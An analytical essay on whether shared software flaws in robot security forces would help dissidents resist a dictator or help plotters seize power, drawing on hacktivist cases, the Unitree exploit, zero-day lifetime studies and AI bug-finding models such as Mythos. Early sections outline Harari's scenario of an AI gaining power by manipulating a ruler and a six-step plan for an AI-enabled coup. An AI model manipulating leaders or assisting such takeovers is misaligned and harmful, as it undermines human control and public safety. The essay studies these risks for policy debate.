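In his essay *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes an AI that gains power by manipulating the person at the top. In SpotMedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that even a very cunning AI would find it hard to amass power in the United States. If it learned to manipulate the president, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. A dictator has usually weakened or removed such institutions, so an AI that controlled him would meet much less resistance.

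Harari considers this kind of takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion. In remarks transcribed by archive.tw, he says the only thing missing is for the people higher up to trust the algorithm enough. A suspicious dictator might therefore avoid such a takeover, but he would have to give up some of the benefits of automation.

Harari's argument applies fairly well to a homogeneous force. A ruler who puts every robot under one control channel removes the generals and police chiefs who might oppose him, but also creates a single target for anyone who wants to replace him. However, the argument is about who controls the ruler, and his subjects would have little reason for hope. An AI, or whoever directed it, would take over, and the same cameras and robots would still be on the streets. The AI would also be hard to remove, since, as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it,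 "You can't send an AI to the gulag."

Harari also does not think that AI is generally bad for dictators. The same review of his book describes his account of Iran, where facial recognition cameras help enforce hijab rules and people receive warnings on their phones within seconds.

Forethought is less confident that a democracy's many institutions would protect it. Congress and the courts can obstruct a president who needs other people to carry out his orders, but they have no force of their own to use against robots.

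### What changed after Mythos

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies Forethought's argument to an existing model, Mythos. According to Anthropic, Mythos found thousands of zero-days (flaws that a system's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The post argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause enough disruption to affect who holds power.

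The post describes how this might happen in six steps. A small group gets early or privileged access to an AI system that is good at hacking. It uses the system to find weaknesses in politically important infrastructure, then times an attack for a disputed election, a succession or some other crisis. The disruption weakens public trust and makes it harder for institutions to work together. The group uses its contacts in politics, the civil service or the security forces to claim authority. Defenders struggle because they do not all have the same tools or information.

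According to the post, the first three steps are the ones Mythos makes more plausible. They resemble the early premises of the argument for the check, and a dissident could in principle carry them out too. Claiming authority is different because it depends on contacts that a colonel or minister usually has and a dissident programmer usually lacks. A commenter on the post made the related point that hackers can already break into alarmingly important systems with ordinary tools, and that the exploit is rarely decisive.

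Mythos could also help defenders. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The post welcomes this but objects that a private company is deciding whose systems deserve protection. If developers do not offer such help to dictatorships, flaws might last longer in a dictator's robots than in a democracy's. But dissidents would not necessarily benefit. Another reader expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries", and the reply suggested that the most exposed states would have weak institutions, a few critical computer systems and poor control over their armed forces. In such a state, the generals may be better placed to seize power than anyone in the opposition.

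All this is informed speculation. The evidence comes from operating systems and browsers rather than armed robots, and neither the post nor the comments describe an actual coup by hacking.

### What each side would have to show

Those who believe that shared flaws are a check on tyranny have to show that automated forces have serious flaws, that people who want a freer government could use those flaws at least as well as rival plotters could, and that the opposition could take power before the robots were working again.

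They also need to say what they are comparing. A regime with flawed robots is probably easier to bring down than one with flawless robots, but it may still be much harder to bring down than one with human soldiers. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, about half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded against human forces. If automation cut the success rate to almost nothing and a shared flaw raised it to 5 per cent, the flaw would have helped, but the opposition would still be far worse off than against human forces.

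Those who fear a coup have to show that a plotter could complete a similar chain of steps. He would have to find the flaw, reach enough units, act before anyone repaired the flaw, and keep control while the owner tried to take the robots back. They also have to show that the flaw makes things worse than they already are. If a dictator already commands every robot, the extra danger to his subjects is that a hacker just as bad could replace him, or that a failed hack could make the robots attack a crowd.

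The argument that shared flaws could enable a coup by hacking is therefore strongest for a democracy, where a president might have to get round robots designed to obey the law. A dictator faces no such obstacle, so the argument that shared flaws could act as a check is strongest for a dictatorship. But both may buy the same robots, and a democracy can become a dictatorship after it has bought them. Forethought wants governments to use advanced AI to strengthen the defences of critical systems before such AI is widely available. If that removed the shared flaws from a democracy's robots, a president could not exploit those flaws to seize power, but nobody could exploit them to stop him if he seized power some other way.

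## Who could use such a flaw: dissidents, insiders or only foreign states?

Dissidents, insiders and foreign intelligence services might all try to use a shared flaw against a ruler's robots. Each would need the skill and money to find it, access to the robots and a safe place to go afterwards.

| | Dissidents | Insiders | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Uneven, though a few may be excellent | Know the system well but may not be hackers | Teams of specialists |
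| Money | Little | Need little | Plenty |
| Access | Usually none | Have it already | Can bribe, recruit or break in |
| Safety | Only in exile or if nobody identifies them | Poor, because few people could have done it | Good, at home |
| Likely aim | A change of government | Conscience, money, revenge or power | Intelligence, leverage or a friendlier ruler |

Dissidents, insiders and foreign states can work together. A foreign intelligence service can recruit a technician, and exiles can get help from a serving police officer. But the argument that shared flaws are a check on tyranny depends mostly on dissidents, who are the most likely to want a freer government and usually have the least money and access.

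### What hackers did to the Belarusian police

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans are the best-documented case of dissidents hacking a police state. In August 2020 President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in an election that the United States and other countries called fraudulent, and he violently put down the protests. The next month a member of the group defaced a government website. A 2021 report carried by the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97 described the group as about 15 self-taught activists who had fled the country. In *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022), a member told the journalist Ryan Gallagher that the group had about 60 members, only about ten of whom took part in the hacking.

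In the summer of 2021 the Cyber-Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, said they had copied databases belonging to the police and the Interior Ministry. According to PortSwigger's *‘Belarus Cyber-Partisans’ say they gained access to all entries in and out*, the data included every citizen's personal details, officers' employment histories and ten years of emergency calls, some from people reporting colleagues who opposed the regime. The group also claimed to have 5.3 million recordings of tapped phone calls. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* (2021) reported that Lukashenko indirectly confirmed the breach on 17 August and told officials to write things by hand.

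The leaks helped the opposition. Gallagher reports that ByPol, an organisation of former police officers, checked the files and used them as evidence when arguing for sanctions. ByPol also built its own facial recognition system from 10 million passport and driving-licence photographs, and used it to identify suspected spies and officers filmed attacking protesters. The Cyber Partisans believe that the fear of exposure deterred worse abuses, which is plausible but hard to check. But the police carried on working, and in November 2021 the country's Supreme Court declared the hackers terrorists.

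In January 2022 the group attacked the state railway, which Russia was using to bring in troops before it invaded Ukraine. It locked the railway's files and offered the key if the Russian troops left and the government freed political prisoners, 50 of them according to *'It Was A Serious Blow'* (Hurnievic, 2022). Ticket sales failed and some trains stopped. The group's spokeswoman said the attack had mostly hit freight and that she did not know whether it had delayed any soldiers. According to NDTV, she also said the hackers had got into the signalling system but left it alone for safety reasons. Dissidents with a similar way into armed robots might hold back for the same reason.

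According to Gallagher's *Hackers in Belarus claim to have disrupted trains* (2022), the group claimed that a second attack in late February halted trains in Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi. The government met neither of the January demands. But a former railway employee told Gallagher that the hacking, together with ByPol's physical attacks on the rail network, disrupted Russian military transport in Belarus for a week in March. He estimated that the railway had repaired about 90 per cent of its systems. Nobody could verify this independently, though the railway opened 50 extra ticket offices during repairs.

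The railway attacks give some support to the idea that a small group can cause lasting disruption, since a week would be a long time for a ruler's robots to stand still. The hackers struck at a favourable moment and were working alongside saboteurs on the ground.

In July 2025 the group and another, Silent Crow, claimed responsibility for an attack on the Russian airline Aeroflot. The airline cancelled dozens of flights but soon resumed most of its schedule. Russian prosecutors confirmed that hackers had caused the disruption.

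### What hackers did at Evin prison

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali ("Ali's Justice") began releasing security camera footage from Evin, a Tehran prison that holds many political prisoners. The group said it had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data several months earlier. The data may not have been hard to take. The prison's control room appeared to be running Windows 7, an operating system that Microsoft no longer repaired, according to an Associated Press account carried by Iran Times (2021).

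Amnesty International's *Iran* (2021) analysed 16 of the clips. Seven showed guards beating or otherwise mistreating prisoners, and others showed overcrowded cells, self-harm and fights between inmates. According to DW's *Videos confirm systemic abuse in Iran's jails*, Iranian officials first claimed that Israel had hired actors to make the videos, then admitted they were real. The head of the prison service accepted responsibility on Twitter, and the head of the judiciary ordered an inquiry.

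The leak made the abuse impossible to deny but did not close the prison or, as far as anyone could tell, change how it treated inmates. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Hacked Iranian Prison Footage Provides Limited Glimpse of Right of Abuses* noted that the prison chief had not yet kept his promise to prevent further mistreatment. The hackers told the broadcaster RFE/RL that his apology was "crocodile tears" and asked whether he had freed any political prisoners. The Jerusalem Post reported that the group later disrupted a website that streams Iranian state television and leaked a sensitive document from the Revolutionary Guards.

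In both countries the hackers took information from the security forces but did not stop them. The police in Belarus and the guards at Evin were people and could go on making arrests and beating prisoners without their databases and cameras. Robots depend much more on their computers, so an intruder who got equally far into a robot force's systems might do far more damage. The cases are therefore better evidence of who can break in than of what a break-in would do to a robot force.

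### Were they really dissidents?

Doubts about who was behind these attacks make them harder to interpret. The head of the Belarusian KGB, the state security service, blamed "foreign special services", according to Current Time. He had an obvious motive to say so, but intelligence services sometimes pose as activists. The security researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, whom Gallagher cites, pointed out that this disguise lets a government deny involvement and makes its leaks look more legitimate. But he thought the Cyber Partisans had the characteristics of a grassroots group.

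Less is known about Edalat-e Ali. It told RFE/RL that its members live and work in Iran and that it is not a foreign operation, but it answered in writing through a messaging app, and its claims are hard to test. CyberScoop's *The potent cyber adversary threatening to further inflame Iranian politics* describes another group, Predatory Sparrow, which attacked Iranian steel mills and has possible ties to Israel. The article says the American government has long accused Iran, too, of hiding behind fake activists.

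If a foreign state secretly helped either group, its success is weaker evidence of what dissidents can do alone. The Cyber Partisan whom Gallagher interviewed laughed at the suggestion of such help. "We're still amateur hacktivists", he said, and added that with a government's budget they would have attacked every day.

However, neither group claims to have worked entirely from outside. The Cyber Partisans said disaffected members of the security forces had helped them, and Edalat-e Ali credited Iranians who had risked their lives. According to Charter 97's *Belsat*, the Cyber Partisans also had to break into government buildings to gain access to the internal network that held the police databases.

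### A flaw in a robot that anyone could buy

Outsiders may be able to find a flaw themselves if they can buy the same robot. In September 2025 the independent researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Chinese company Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker could use it to take complete control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), also credits Konstantin Severov with finding the flaw and confirms that the four models share the same firmware (built-in software).

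Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could take over other Unitree robots near it with no further human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum reports no attack on a real fleet. But an attacker could in principle use the same flaw to stop or take over machines that look quite different from one another. One customer, Nottinghamshire Police in England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said the researchers had tried to warn the force but received no reply.

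This is good evidence that two or three people without a government's resources can find a serious shared flaw in a robot on sale, but weaker evidence about a ruler's armed force. Unitree's robots are affordable enough for people to buy one and take it apart at home. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, says that researchers concentrate on them partly because of the price. A ruler who commissions his own design can keep it off the market, so a dissident might have to steal one to study it. But that design would cost the ruler much more, and it may keep its flaws for longer because few outsiders have examined it. If he buys a popular model to save money, exiles can buy the same model and look for flaws in it.

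The ruler's technicians could also protect Unitree robots by connecting them only to an isolated network and switching off Bluetooth, as Mayoral-Vilches advises. And most researchers who find a flaw try to get it fixed. Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May and published four months later, only after the company had stopped replying. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. A flaw can help dissidents only if somebody finds it and keeps quiet, which also leaves every other owner of the robot exposed.

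### Insiders already have the keys

A technician who runs a robot force already has the access and knowledge that a hacker would have to steal. She can log in to the control system, knows which alarms work and may be able to send updates that every robot accepts as genuine. She might not even need a flaw, because the robots would treat her order like any other.

Suppliers have similar access. A private company, Todes, built the Belarusian Interior Ministry's passport database, and builders usually know a system's weak points better than the officials who use it. They may also leave themselves a way in. Before finding the 2025 flaw, Makris and Finisterre discovered one in an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found a certain web service could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch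 live pictures from those that were online. Makris does not know whether Unitree leaves such openings on purpose or through carelessness. Such an opening might be useful to the supplier, its government or any stranger who found it.

Rulers know that insiders are dangerous and can screen them for loyalty. They can hire from families, regions or parties that depend on the regime's survival, pay insiders well, have informers watch them and threaten their relatives. Aliaksandr Azarau, a Belarusian police lieutenant colonel, resigned in 2020 after, he says, hearing commanders order attacks on peaceful protesters. He fled to Poland and joined ByPol. Gallagher reports that security agents then searched his 68-year-old mother's home and visited people who had telephoned her.

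A ruler can also divide the work so that nobody can do much alone, as democracies sometimes do. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with an administrator's access, leaked secret files in 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to require two people for some sensitive tasks. Its director also said it would cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate their work.

Suppose a ruler employs 20 administrators, each with a 5 per cent chance of being willing to sabotage the robots. If any administrator can send an update alone, the chance that at least one is willing to sabotage them is about 64 per cent. If the ruler splits the administrators into two departments of ten and requires both to approve every update, the chance that each department contains a willing saboteur is only about 16 per cent. The saboteurs would then have to find each other without first approaching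 a loyal colleague. This calculation assumes that loyalties are independent, but a massacre or a lost war might turn many administrators against the ruler at once.

These precautions have drawbacks for the ruler. Urgent repairs will take longer if two departments must approve everything, and an administrator hired for loyalty may be worse at spotting a flaw. But a small staff makes a saboteur easier to catch, because only a few people could have sent the file that stopped the robots.

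An administrator with access may act from conscience, as Azarau says he did when he resigned, but may instead sell that access to a criminal or lend it to a general. The ruler's screening removes the people most likely to oppose him on principle, and may leave those who are loyal mainly to money or to a rival inside the regime.

### Why a foreign state might do nothing

A foreign intelligence service has skilled staff, money and a safe place to work, so it could probably find and use a shared flaw more reliably than anyone else. But it may prefer to spy through a police force's robots rather than stop them. It could see through their cameras, learn whom the police are following and read their orders, possibly for years. If it stops the robots, the ruler's engineers will start looking for the flaw, and the service may lose its access on the first day. It might accept that loss in a war or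 if it badly wanted the ruler gone, but it is unlikely to do so just because of a mass protest.

Governments that find a zero-day have to choose between using it and telling the manufacturer. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, but says the NSA's hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

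The United States makes the choice through the vulnerabilities equities process, which the journalist Kim Zetter describes in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that finds a zero-day submits it with a recommendation to disclose or withhold. Within one business day, a secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board, such as the CIA, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They have five days to say how each option would affect their work, and if they cannot agree, they vote. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency must do so within seven business days. If it decides to withhold the flaw, it reconsiders each year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are using it.

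The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing flaws, putting the public's interest in cybersecurity first unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement, or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements, are exempt from its review. A president can also change the process, because it is mostly policy and not law.

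Little is known about how the process works in practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023 but does not give the number of flaws withheld. Ten of the 39 were flaws from earlier years that the government had kept secret until the board reconsidered them. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If 39 was 90 per cent of the total, the government withheld about four, not counting any that escaped review. Even a handful could matter, because one flaw is enough to stop a homogeneous force.

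The process can also work against dissidents. Suppose American intelligence finds a flaw in a robot that both an American city and a foreign dictator use. Disclosing the flaw lets the manufacturer repair it, which protects the Americans but also the dictator's robots. If only the dictator uses the robot, keeping the flaw secret puts few Americans at risk, so the board has less reason to disclose it. The dissidents' best hope is then a flaw that a foreign agency has kept for its own purposes, and the agency would decide whether and when to use it.

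A foreign government may not want the dissidents to win. It may fear chaos or prefer another general to a free election. Even help from a friendly government would give the ruler evidence that his opponents were foreign agents, an accusation that Lukashenko's security chief in Belarus made anyway.

### Does AI narrow the gap?

AI has made flaws much easier to find. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that Mythos, Anthropic's bug-finding model, found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026. Microsoft could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them, it reports. Criminals are also using such tools. In May, Google said with high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit a zero-day, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026),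 a commentary from a security company that sells flaw-finding tools. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

At first, the strongest tools went to organisations that were already powerful. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that only the 40 members of Anthropic's programme could use Mythos, and that OpenAI also limited a similar model to members of its own programme. Exiled Belarusians were unlikely to belong to either programme. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run without its maker monitoring them. A small group of dissidents can therefore now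 do some of the work that once needed a large team.

Some people doubt that this matters much. One commenter on *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about an article by the cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway, argued that AI mostly finds variations on familiar kinds of flaw that software companies had never bothered to look for. He expected a large clean-up and then a trickle of new finds. Another objected that most intruders get in with passwords they have stolen or tricked people into revealing, not through software flaws. If that is also true of robots, an insider with a password may remain more useful than a very good AI model.

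The ruler can use AI to find flaws too. His engineers can give a model the robots' source code, which a dissident probably does not have, and can pay for longer searches. But they have to find nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose the software has 100 serious flaws, the engineers find and repair 90, and a dissident finds five. If the two searches are independent, there is about a 42 per cent chance that at least one of her five still works.

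The searches may not be independent, though. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The shop's staff had noticed that once one person found a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports soon followed. If the dissident and the ruler's engineers use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the engineers may already have repaired all five of hers. AI then helps her most if the ruler is careless or slow to repair flaws, or if she has a model that he does not. Another state is the actor most likely to have a better model than the ruler.

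Repeated discovery also makes it harder for states to keep flaws secret. Zetter cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, in which a set of zero-days generally stayed usable for seven years or more. That was before AI tools let many people search the same code. An intelligence service that expects others to find its flaw within weeks has less reason to save it for spying, and might use it sooner or disclose it. Hathaway writes that both the United States and China now have AI that finds flaws, so neither can assume that it alone knows about one.

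Governments may also learn about flaws that others found. In 2026 the United States set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks reports of AI-discovered flaws and passes them to the companies that can fix them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Department of War, which also conducts cyberattacks, among the agencies that run it, so people in that department could see some flaws before anyone repairs them. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts say the government's promises for the programme were overblown.

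AI does less to help dissidents gain access or stay safe. A model may find a way to hack a robot, but if the robots accept orders only from a closed network, someone still has to get into the building. The Cyber Partisans could work on the police databases from abroad only after someone inside Belarus had opened the network, at the risk of prison or worse.

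## How long does a flaw stay usable?

A flaw is open to attack from the day someone has a working exploit until engineers have repaired the last affected unit. That period can last days or many years. Anyone who hopes to use a flaw to stop a ruler's robots at a chosen moment may find that it is gone by the time people are on the streets.

### From the first mistake to the last repair

Suppose in January 2027 a programmer at the manufacturer of the imagined city's 2,000 robots forgets to make the update installer check who sent a file. For two years nobody notices and the mistake does no harm. In January 2029 an exile who has bought one of the robots finds the flaw, and by February she has a working exploit, which she keeps secret. In 2031 a security researcher finds the same flaw and tells the manufacturer, which spends three months writing and testing a repair. It takes another six weeks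 for the repair to reach the last robot, which has been in a workshop.

The exile could have attacked at any time from February 2029 until the repair arrived. For most of that time the flaw was a zero-day, so neither the manufacturer nor the city knew it existed.

Releasing the repair protects the robots that install it but puts the others in more danger, because anyone can compare the new software with the old and work out what the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes this happening with Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025. At least two groups of hackers used a flaw in it before Microsoft released a repair, and three more began using it afterwards.

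### How long secret exploits used to last

The best evidence on how long flaws stay secret predates current AI tools. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for RAND. The exploits came from a private group of exploit developers, whom they code-named BUSBY.

For 127 of these exploits, Ablon and Bogart could estimate the time between BUSBY discovering the underlying flaw and somebody else publishing it. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error running from about 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted about a year and a half or less, half lasted about five years or less, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends partly on extrapolation. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system clearly affected how long an exploit lasted,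 although an effect could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated that about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days goes stale in a typical year because outsiders find and publish the flaws. They used a different method to calculate the average life, so neither figure can be worked out from the other.

Some flaws never go away. Thirteen of the 207 exploits used flaws in products that their makers had stopped updating. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal". Another 21 exploits still worked on older versions of a product but not on the latest, because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, apparently without noticing the flaw. A ruler who kept his robots for twenty years after their manufacturer went bankrupt would have immortal flaws in all of them.

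*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that people rediscover flaws more often than the RAND figure suggests. The study examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in two web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the fix became public. By that measure, 12.7 per cent of all the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

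An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the browsers because Herr and his co-authors had counted some duplicate reports from Google's testing system. They removed these after other researchers commented.

The two studies looked at different flaws, since BUSBY kept its flaws secret and those in *Taking Stock* came from people who reported what they found. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods. Neither study could count a flaw that two secretive groups had both found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study and adds that its small dataset may also be unusual.

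If a robot force uses a popular model that many researchers take apart, the Android rate may be the better guide to how long a flaw stays usable. The RAND figures may be more relevant if the design is built only for the ruler.

### The odds that a flaw survives

If a flaw is equally likely to come to light in any month, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it is still secret after a time t is

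exp(−t / L)

where L is the average life of such flaws and exp is the exponential function. Ablon and Bogart used this model to estimate their average, because it fitted their data reasonably well.

| Average life (L) | Still usable after one month | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 99% | 87% | 48% |
| One year | 92% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Three months | 72% | 2% | Practically zero |

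The average life of three months only illustrates what might happen if people constantly searched the robots' software with AI tools, and nobody has measured such a figure. The formula also slightly overestimates how long young flaws last. With an average life of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of exploits will be gone after about two years, but in the RAND data a quarter were gone after only a year and a half.

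Suppose that moments when a stoppage could bring down the ruler, such as a general strike or a disputed succession, come at random and on average once every two years. Under the same model, the chance that one comes before the flaw disappears is L / (L + 2), where L is the average lifetime of a flaw in years. That is about 78 per cent if L is 6.9 years, but only 11 per cent if it is three months. Waiting for the right moment is therefore likely to work only if the flaw is long-lived.

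### How fast attacks and repairs are now

Attackers now often use a flaw before a repair exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before the repair came out. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after the repair came out.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a more recent report from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, identified 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. For about 23 per cent of them, the attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published in the standard catalogue, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that some of these flaws were not zero-days,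 because companies had announced them before the catalogue entries appeared. The median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

The figures of minus seven days and 80 days are compatible because Mandiant took an average and counted from the repair, while VulnCheck took the median, counted from publication and included old flaws that attackers had only just started using. Both figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have used. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited ones for every 100 that were published.

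Zero-day attacks have not become steadily more common either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, not including any that went unnoticed.

Owners have fallen further behind with repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied for an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. The records cover flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. In 2025, 35 per cent of affected installations were still unrepaired after 28 days, up from 27 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent had no prospect of repair in the near future. According to SecurityWeek, the Verizon report put the median time for complete repair at 43 days, up from 32.

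Abbasi says defenders closed more flaws than in any earlier year, and the median time between detecting a flaw on a machine and closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of installations needing repair had grown almost eightfold in four years. Qualys sells automatic repair tools, so it has an interest in concluding that people cannot keep up, though the growing backlog is hard to dispute.

If the imagined city repaired its robots at the rate in these records, 700 of the 2,000 would still be open to attack after four weeks. The city should be able to do much better, because its robots are all of one kind, with one owner and one update channel, while a company has to repair hundreds of programs on machines its staff are using. The city could send a repair to every robot within an hour if it were willing to risk sending them all a faulty repair. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now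 recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

### What AI has changed since April 2026

The Verizon data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they do not show the effects of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and in the accompanying paper, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable" at computer security tasks.

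In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern during testing was that Mythos could also turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. Defenders used to have some time while attackers did this work. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and one exploit in ten took them more than 90 days. If a model can do the work in hours, attackers can use a new flaw sooner, and they have longer to exploit a published one before owners install the fix.

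In independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That result is more relevant to robots because industrial control systems also run machinery.

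However, the simulated networks had no active defences, and AISI planned to add monitoring and real-time responses to later tests. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI's researchers could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Someone also had to give the model network access before it could start. Robots that a ruler monitored closely would be a harder target than the networks in these tests.

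Defenders benefit from the same skills. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, Mythos reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in earlier tests with another Anthropic model. Anthropic argues that such models will also help programmers write new software with far fewer flaws.

The ruler's access to his robots' source code would help him find their flaws. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than an earlier Anthropic model, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code.

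But when Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had repaired less than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. By the middle of the year, Garrity could trace only 126 published flaws to the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported, and attackers were known to have used one of the 126. He also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect and that the claims made for it go beyond the evidence.

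That is a fair reading of the first few months, but it may not hold. Evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published, as Garrity himself notes, and few people had access to the strongest models. The small number of published flaws may also mean that many others have not been repaired yet.

AI therefore shortens the life of a flaw only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. If a manufacturer uses such a model to check its robots and repairs everything within a week, a dissident's secret exploit might last for weeks instead of years. But a manufacturer with 5,000 findings and ten engineers will leave most of the flaws unfixed, and more people will know about them.

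Even if each flaw lasts less time, an attacker may still have one she can use. The average number she has at any time is the number she finds each year multiplied by their average life in years. If she found one every two years and they lasted 6.9 years on average, she would have between three and four, and about a 97 per cent chance of having at least one. If the average life fell to three months and she found flaws no faster, that chance would fall to about 12 per cent. But if AI also let her find one every month, it would return to about 95 per cent. These figures assume that she finds flaws at random times and that each repair removes only one. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up her searches more than it speeds up the ruler's repairs.

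### Cutting the force off from public networks

A ruler could try to make his robots' flaws useless by connecting the robots only to a network with no link to the internet. This isolation would stop strangers abroad from probing the robots or logging in with a stolen password. For dissidents outside the country, it may be a bigger obstacle than the repair of any particular flaw.

Keeping computers offline has failed against a determined state. The Stuxnet worm damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme by infecting computers that had no internet connection, probably through a USB drive. It relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software, as Ablon and Bogart note.

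An isolated force is still exposed to its suppliers, because it needs new software from them. Kutscher describes hackers who broke into companies that provide online software, stole keys and used them to enter the systems of those companies' customers. This exact attack would not work on an isolated police force, but if someone tampered with an update at the supplier, a technician could carry it past the guards and install it without suspecting anything.

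Insiders already have access, and they can be hard to spot. In the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 that involved North Koreans working in companies' IT departments, the median time to detection was 122 days.

The robots also have to work in public. They need radio to stay in contact with headquarters, and anyone nearby can jam it or try to send false messages. An infected Unitree robot could take over others near it, so one captured robot might be enough to start an attack on a force whose radios had a similar flaw. Cameras, microphones and satellite navigation receivers have to accept outside signals too, and an opponent can supply misleading ones.

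Isolation also slows the owner's repairs. If the robots share a private network, the delay may be short, since technicians need only check the update and carry it to one computer, which can send it to all the others. If the ruler distrusts even a private network, the city's 20 technicians have to update each robot by hand. At half an hour a robot, that would take them about two days, and the ruler would have to take robots off the streets in batches.

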